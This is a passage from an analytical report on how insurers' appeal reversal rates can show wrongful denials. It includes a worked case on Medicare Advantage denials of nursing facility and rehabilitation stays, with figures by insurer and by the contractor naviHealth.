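A better test would follow a state that introduced automatic review in Medicaid. If the suggestion is right, plans should start overturning more of their own denials soon after the change. Investigators could re-review a sample of the denials that plans overturned before and after the change. If the share that were wrongful stayed the same or rose, plans were probably catching more mistakes, but if it fell sharply, they were probably conceding sound denials to avoid a ruling.

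### Favouring the party who can appeal

Fear of reversal can also affect the first decision. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models a trial judge who has no preference between the two parties. The judge gains δ if the case ends with the right outcome and loses *k* if an appeal court reverses the decision. The losing party chooses how much effort to put into finding a mistake, and effort is less of a burden for the party with more resources. The appeal court reverses if the loser proves a mistake and usually defers to the judge otherwise.

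If *k* equals δ, the judge rules for whichever side is more likely to be right. If *k* is larger, the judge favours the stronger party in close cases, because the weaker party is less likely to find a mistake. If *k* is smaller, the judge favours the weaker party and relies on the stronger one to expose any error.

In Hübert's illustrative example, effort is almost twice as burdensome for the weaker party, and *k* is six times δ. The weaker party then needs more than a 56 percent chance of being right to win. If the judge doesn't mind being reversed, a chance of just over 30 percent is enough. Cameron and Kornhauser were more optimistic about appeals partly because they assumed that judges don't mind being reversed.

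How hard the judge works also depends on *k*. When the judge's own investigation is reliable, a judge who strongly dislikes reversal generally works harder because of appeals. A judge who cares little about reversal works less and leaves the losing party to find the mistakes.

Hübert's model is about lawsuits between two parties, but a similar bias could arise in decisions about benefit claims. An adjudicator who fears reversal might grant a close claim from someone with a lawyer and refuse an equally strong one from someone without. An operator saving money by refusing people who won't appeal would produce a similar pattern, but the size of the claim shouldn't matter to an adjudicator who only wants to avoid reversal. An investigator can test for the difference by re-reviewing close cases and comparing the results for small and large claims.

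### When the reversal rate becomes a target

Insurers now publish their reversal rates, partly so that consumers can compare them, and a regulator could easily turn the rate into a target. Suppose 200 people appeal an insurer's denials and only the 100 with valid requests win, so the reversal rate is 50 percent. The regulator tells the insurer to lower the rate to 20 percent. The table shows five ways the insurer could do this.

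| Response | Appeals filed | Dismissed | Conceded, not counted | Decided | Reversed | Valid requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make fewer wrongful denials | 125 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 25 | 0 |
| Uphold more denials on appeal | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Dismiss more appeals on technical grounds | 200 | 75 | 0 | 125 | 25 | 75 |
| Make filing harder | 125 | 0 | 0 | 125 | 25 | 75 |
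| Concede before the appeal counts | 200 | 0 | 75 | 125 | 25 | 0 |

The published rate is 20 percent in every row, but only the first response improves the original decisions. Making filing harder produces the same appeal record as making fewer wrongful denials. The number of denials would help to tell them apart, since it should fall by 75 if the insurer has corrected its decisions and stay the same if people have stopped appealing. But a change in the mix of requests can also change the number of denials, so the best evidence would come from re-reviewing a random sample of decisions.

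Such a target would also conflict with a Medicare Advantage plan's star rating, because each extra denial the plan upholds risks an adverse ruling. Upholding more denials to meet the target would be safer in Medicaid and the marketplace.

The proposed federal rule on insurers' reports would help because it would also require insurers to publish how many requests remain denied after appeal. An insurer that upheld more denials would then have to report the increase. The figures would still leave out people who never appealed.

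### How to check for a managed record

An investigator should start by comparing the operator's own reversals with those of the outside reviewer. Suppose two insurers each receive 1,000 appeals, and every denial they uphold goes to outside review. The first overturns 900 of its denials, and the reviewer reverses 5 of the remaining 100. The second overturns 200, and the reviewer reverses 480 of the remaining 800. The first insurer looks far more accurate if judged only by its outside reversal rate, which is 5 percent compared with 60 percent for the second, even though 905 of its patients won their appeals, compared with 680 of the second insurer's. The second insurer's appeals staff are missing many errors, while the first insurer's record could reflect either worse first decisions or a willingness to concede doubtful cases.

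Anyone checking the record needs to count concessions separately, noting the date, the reason and whether the appellant had a lawyer. An operator that often concedes just before a hearing, and mostly to people with lawyers, may be avoiding rulings, although the lawyers may also have supplied decisive evidence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that agencies report overturn, settlement and withdrawal rates to senior staff every quarter, along with the cases the agency itself is appealing. It found that agencies were particularly poor at learning from cases they had settled.

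The investigator should next check what happens to the rule behind each appeal the operator loses or concedes. An operator that accepts that a rule is wrong should stop applying it altogether, even to people who have not appealed. If it pays the appellants but keeps refusing identical requests for the same reason, it is treating appeals as a running cost. The investigator should also record the dates of any changes to the appeal process itself, such as the Board of Immigration Appeals' new deadline.

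The last check is to look for a type of claim that never reaches a binding ruling. Suppose 20 percent of an insurer's appeals normally reach one, but none of the 400 appeals about one exclusion has. At the normal rate there would be about 80 rulings, so chance is not a reasonable explanation. The claims may be too small for anyone to pursue that far, which the investigator can test by looking at other claims of similar value. Suppose those reach rulings at the usual rate, and the insurer has conceded every appeal about the exclusion while continuing to apply it to new claims. Then the insurer is probably conceding to avoid a ruling on the exclusion, either because it expects to lose or because losing would be too damaging to risk.

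## A worked case: nursing facility denials in Medicare Advantage

In June 2026 the US health department's Inspector General published two reports on Medicare Advantage patients who needed more care after a hospital stay. Together they give enough figures to apply the whole procedure to one set of denials. The investigators collected data on requests that 19 insurers, or contractors working for them, processed in June 2024. These insurers covered 29.3 million people, or 86 percent of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

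The requests were for three kinds of care. A skilled nursing facility provides short-term nursing and therapy. An inpatient rehabilitation facility provides intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. A long-term care hospital treats people with several serious conditions, who stay more than 25 days on average. AHA (2024) reminded the Inspector General that plans may not apply stricter criteria to this care than traditional Medicare does. The stated objective is therefore to approve requests for care that traditional Medicare would cover and refuse the rest.

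The rates and costs below come from KFF's comparison of the three services. The nursing facility count comes from *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a MedPage Today article. The hospital counts come from Dehoff's *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans* (2026).

| | Skilled nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term care hospital |
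|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 109,400 | 19,400 | 3,200 |
| Average cost of a stay in traditional Medicare | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |

### Floors and ceilings

Plans issued about 13,500 nursing facility denials. Patients and their doctors appealed 2,445 of them, and plans overturned 2,313. If every overturned denial was wrongful, at least 17 percent of all the denials were wrongful. The same calculation gives a floor for the hospitals. The ceiling for each service assumes that every unappealed denial was also wrongful. The lower ceiling assumes instead that wrongly denied patients were at least as likely to appeal as other denied patients.

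| | Skilled nursing facility | Rehabilitation hospital | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, as a share of denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Ceiling, as a share of denials | 99% | 82% | 77% |
| Lower ceiling, as a share of denials | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Floor, as a share of requests | 2.1% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Ceiling, as a share of requests | 12% | 44% | 50% |
| Lower ceiling, as a share of requests | 12% | 23% | 23% |

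Nursing facility stays have the highest reversal rate of the three services but the fewest reversals per request. Out of every 1,000 requests for each service, plans denied and later approved 21 nursing facility stays, 72 rehabilitation hospital stays and 84 long-term hospital stays. A regulator who ranked the services by reversal rate would put nursing facilities first, even though patients who requested either type of hospital stay were at least three times as likely to be denied and then approved. Nursing facilities do have the most reversals in total, with 2,313 compared with about 1,400 for rehabilitation hospitals and 270 for long-term hospitals, because many more patients request them.

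The floors do not prove that wrongful denials are rarer at nursing facilities, because the ranges overlap. If 68 percent of nursing facility denials were wrongful, wrongful denials would make up 8.4 percent of requests there, the same as the floor for long-term care hospitals.

Appeal rates rise with the cost of the stay. More appeals usually bring in weaker cases, but that explains at most part of the lower reversal rate for hospitals. If the 18 percent of denied long-term hospital patients with the strongest cases had also won 95 percent of their appeals, and everyone else who appealed had lost, plans would still have overturned about 48 percent of the appealed denials. They actually overturned 36 percent. For rehabilitation hospitals, the same calculation gives 55 percent, compared with an actual rate of 43 percent. Either the hospital denials were sounder or plans handled those appeals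 differently.

### The spread among insurers

Nursing facility denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent, but both extremes come from insurers that received few requests. The lowest rate reflects one denial in 242 requests, and Molina, which had the highest rate, received 591. UnitedHealth and Humana received far more requests, and their rates were close to the average. UnitedHealth denied 12.9 percent of 41,486 requests, and Humana denied 13.5 percent of 26,450.

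The large insurers' denial rates stand out more for long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals. Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that CVS denied 80 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, Humana 72 percent and UnitedHealth 71 percent, while the other 16 insurers together denied 42 percent. For rehabilitation hospitals, UnitedHealth denied 66 percent, Humana 54, CVS 51 and the rest 41. The insurance arm of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center denied only 8 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals. Its parent group runs hospitals, which may make it easier for the insurer to get patients' records.

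For-profit contracts denied 13 percent of nursing facility requests, compared with 8 percent for nonprofit contracts, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026). The Inspector General thought financial incentives might be part of the reason. But UnitedHealth and Humana, both for-profit, received 62 percent of the requests, so this is largely a comparison of a few national companies with smaller insurers. Region, contractor and patients' health could each explain some of the gap.

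Overturn rates varied even more. Humana overturned 14 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials, and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan overturned 86 percent. CVS overturned more than 80 percent of its appealed rehabilitation denials but only 10 percent of its appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. A single company-wide attitude to appeals would not produce both of CVS's rates.

UnitedHealth received 42 percent of the nursing facility appeals and overturned its denial in 99.7 percent of them. That works out to about 1,027 appeals, with the denial upheld in three. The other insurers together overturned about 91 percent of their appealed denials, though Healthcare Dive attributed the high average overturn rate largely to UnitedHealth.

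UnitedHealth upheld only three in a thousand appealed denials, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary case-by-case review. Under Halberstam's formula, a reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time reverses only 95 percent of denials even if all of them are wrong. To reverse 99.7 percent, UnitedHealth's staff would have needed almost perfect judgement, and almost every appealed denial would have had to be wrong. It seems more likely that the appeals were very easy to decide, perhaps because a missing record had arrived, or that the company approved nearly all of them as a matter of policy. If none of UnitedHealth's reversals counts as an error, the floor on errors for nursing facilities drops from 17 to 9.5 percent of denials.

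### naviHealth and other reviewers

UnitedHealth's contractor naviHealth processed half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers that reviewed requests in-house denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. At the in-house rate, naviHealth would have issued about 1,600 fewer denials that month. It also handled more than a third of the hospital requests and denied 73 percent of those for long-term care hospitals and 68 percent of those for rehabilitation hospitals.

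The overturn rate was 97 percent for naviHealth's nursing facility denials and, assuming its patients appealed at the same rate as others, a little over 90 percent for the rest. Because these rates are close, naviHealth's higher denial rate is more useful evidence. Together with its higher overturn rate, it suggests that naviHealth set a higher threshold for approving care, provided that overturned denials are a fair measure of wrongful ones.

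There are two reasons for caution. Nobody assigned requests to reviewers at random, so naviHealth may have received weaker ones. The insurers that hired it also decided the appeals, so the 97 percent partly reflects their policies. UnitedHealth received about 41,500 nursing facility requests and naviHealth processed about 54,700, so at least 13,000 came from other insurers. Separate overturn rates for those insurers would show whether the pattern comes from naviHealth or from UnitedHealth.

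LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit providers of care for older people, blames naviHealth's algorithm for the errors. UnitedHealth says in the nH Predict lawsuit that its staff stopped using that tool for prior authorization a year before these requests.

### Nursing home residents

Some nursing home residents need a higher level of care there after a hospital stay. Plans and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for these residents, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Given the overall denial rate of 12 percent, these residents must have accounted for about one in twenty requests and roughly 15 percent of denials.

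Insurers gave the investigators two reasons. Some said that residents could return to the nursing home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others said that residents with severe conditions, such as cognitive impairment, could not "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. The first reason may be sound in many cases, because nursing homes have nurses on staff. A group with more borderline requests would also have a higher denial rate under the same threshold. The second reason is weaker, because patients can need skilled nursing care without taking part in therapy. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* lists tube feeding and wound care among the services a skilled nursing facility provides.

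Both reasons also save the plan money. Residents with dementia may be less able to appeal, so an insurer relying on people not appealing would probably refuse them more often. Re-reviewing residents' requests alongside equally strong ones from other patients would test this.

In a July letter, members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) pointed out that naviHealth's denial rate for residents was nearly 50 percent higher than other insurers'. If naviHealth handled half of these requests, the rates were about 48 percent for naviHealth and 32 percent for the others. Residents are such a small group that this difference explains less than one percentage point of the overall gap between naviHealth and the other reviewers, so most of the gap must come from other patients.

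### Four explanations

**Saving money.** If plans follow the spending rule, they should refuse expensive care most often, and denial rates do rise with the cost of a stay. The plans also lost little money on appeals, after which they still avoided 83 percent of the nursing facility stays and 87 percent of the hospital stays they had refused. For every 100 nursing facility denials, the plans saved about $1.3 million at traditional Medicare's prices, minus whatever they spent on home care or therapy instead.

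The link between cost and denials also has an innocent explanation. *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026) cites AHIP, the insurers' trade group, which pointed out that the Inspector General had found waste in this kind of care. An earlier study estimated that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. An insurer applying the rules honestly might therefore refuse many rehabilitation requests. But that doesn't explain why UnitedHealth refused 66 percent and the smaller insurers 41 percent, unless their patients differed greatly.

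According to the Becker's article *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, AHIP repeated the insurers' usual explanation, that doctors send records late, and added that some facilities are outside the insurer's network. Late records explain a 95 percent overturn rate much better than network status does, since an appeal doesn't change which facilities are in the network.

But hospital staff arrange all three kinds of care, so poor paperwork should affect all three. If late records explain nearly all of the nursing facility reversals, it is unclear why they led to reversals in fewer than half of the appeals about hospitals. Meredith Freed, a KFF analyst, told NBC News, in *Medicare Advantage plans denied prior authorization requests at unusually high rates*, that doctors' errors could explain some refusals, but that the unusually high denial rates "seem to undercut that point".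 Appeals also took six days on average, and 17 percent took ten days or more, which is a long time for a patient to wait in a hospital bed for a missing record.

Automatic independent review gives plans a reason to concede appeals, but a weaker one when the care is expensive. This could explain why plans overturn their nursing facility denials but uphold their hospital denials. If an adverse ruling costs a plan $20,000 on top of the care itself, the plan should overturn a nursing facility denial when the chance of reversal on review exceeds 44 percent. The threshold is 55 percent for a rehabilitation hospital and 68 percent for a long-term care hospital.

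Fear of review could explain the direction of the gap, but it can't easily explain a gap as large as 95 to 43 percent. Suppose most nursing facility denials were sound, with only a 10 percent chance of reversal. A plan would concede them only if an adverse ruling cost it more than $144,000. With a penalty that large, it should also concede any rehabilitation denial with more than a 14 percent chance of reversal and any long-term hospital denial with more than a 23 percent chance. Yet plans upheld more than half of both kinds of denial. So either the outside reviewer almost never sides with patients in those cases, or many of the nursing facility denials were weak. The differences between insurers point to other causes too, since Humana and CVS face the same automatic review but treated rehabilitation appeals in opposite ways.

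The reversals may reflect plain inaccuracy in the initial decisions. Rosemary Bartholomew, lead author on both reports, told NBC News that the nursing facility reversals suggested "a breakdown happening at that first request step". Rushed reviewers or vague criteria could cause such a breakdown. Inaccuracy should also produce wrongful approvals, which the investigators did not look for. It might explain why the results for hospitals were different, if staff find the coverage rules for nursing facilities harder to apply.

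The insurers knew the results of their own appeals, and a company that reverses all but three of a thousand denials in a month has a strong reason to look at how it makes them. Yet UnitedHealth denied 12.6 percent of nursing facility requests in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations letter describes this as an increase amounting to thousands of extra denials a year. At June's volume, the increase would be about 1,500 denials a year, and a difference of 0.3 points in one month could be chance. The figures are better evidence that the rate had not fallen, which suggests that the company, deliberately or not, was not learning from its appeals.

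### How the insurers and the regulator responded

UnitedHealth did not comment on the reports when they came out. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, objected that the data were two years old and that insurers had since dropped more than 15 percent of their prior authorizations in the programme. The 2024 rates may therefore not apply to 2026, but the cuts seem to have largely missed nursing facilities. KFF found that 95 percent of members in 2026 were in plans that required prior authorization for nursing facility stays.

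The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which regulates the plans, neither agreed nor disagreed with the Inspector General's five recommendations. These included collecting data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and fixing whatever causes the nursing facility reversals. All five remain open, and the Inspector General expects an update on 7 December 2026. The regulator began a pilot this year to collect more detailed figures for each plan and service, and expects to require reporting from 2027.

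### What to conclude, and what to ask for

Plans almost certainly refused some nursing facility stays that met Medicare's rules. Late records and concessions made for tactical reasons could not plausibly explain all 2,313 reversals, and the Inspector General's random sample from 2019 had already found wrongful denials across Medicare Advantage. In June 2024, getting UnitedHealth to cover a stay it had refused clearly depended mainly on whether anyone appealed.

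Weak first reviews combined with a readiness to concede probably best explain the nursing facility figures. Cost probably affects how strict plans are, given the differences between services and between insurers, but confidence in that should be moderate until someone compares similar patients. The claim that plans chose whom to refuse by predicting who would not appeal has much less support. *Big Medicare insurers often deny requests for nursing-home stays* (Mathews, 2026) reports Bartholomew's comment that people who did not appeal may have received cheaper care, such as home health, but that the investigation had not focused on this. Some of them may have been content with that care.

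The senators asked UnitedHealthcare for yearly counts of requests, denials, appeals and reversals at each type of facility, and for the number of patients who were refused again after winning an appeal. Those counts would help update the floors and test the allegation of repeat denials, but they would not show why the company reversed itself. An investigator would need the dated contents of individual files to learn that, and could ask each large insurer for a random sample of 200 overturned nursing facility denials and 200 that nobody appealed. The request would cover when each record arrived, whether the insurer had requested it before refusing, and what reason staff recorded for any reversal. Independent reviewers would then apply Medicare's rules to each file.

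| What reviewers find in most overturned denials | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The file already met the rules when the plan refused | Poor first decisions, or a threshold stricter than Medicare's |
| The decisive record arrived later, although the plan had asked for it | Missing information from doctors |
| The decisive record arrived later, and the plan had never asked | Missing information that the plan could have prevented |
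| The file never met the rules | Concession to avoid independent review |

If most files fall in the first row, the investigator should add a sample of approvals. Many wrongful approvals would point to inaccuracy, while very few would point to a strict threshold. The outside reviewer's reversal rates for each service would help explain why plans defend their hospital denials.

HHS OIG has started part of this work. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations' Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024) describes a review of medical records from a sample of cases to find how often plans refused care that met Medicare's rules. The office expects to finish in fiscal year 2028. If its reviewers also note which records the plan had when it refused, the sample could separate bad first decisions from refusals caused by late paperwork.
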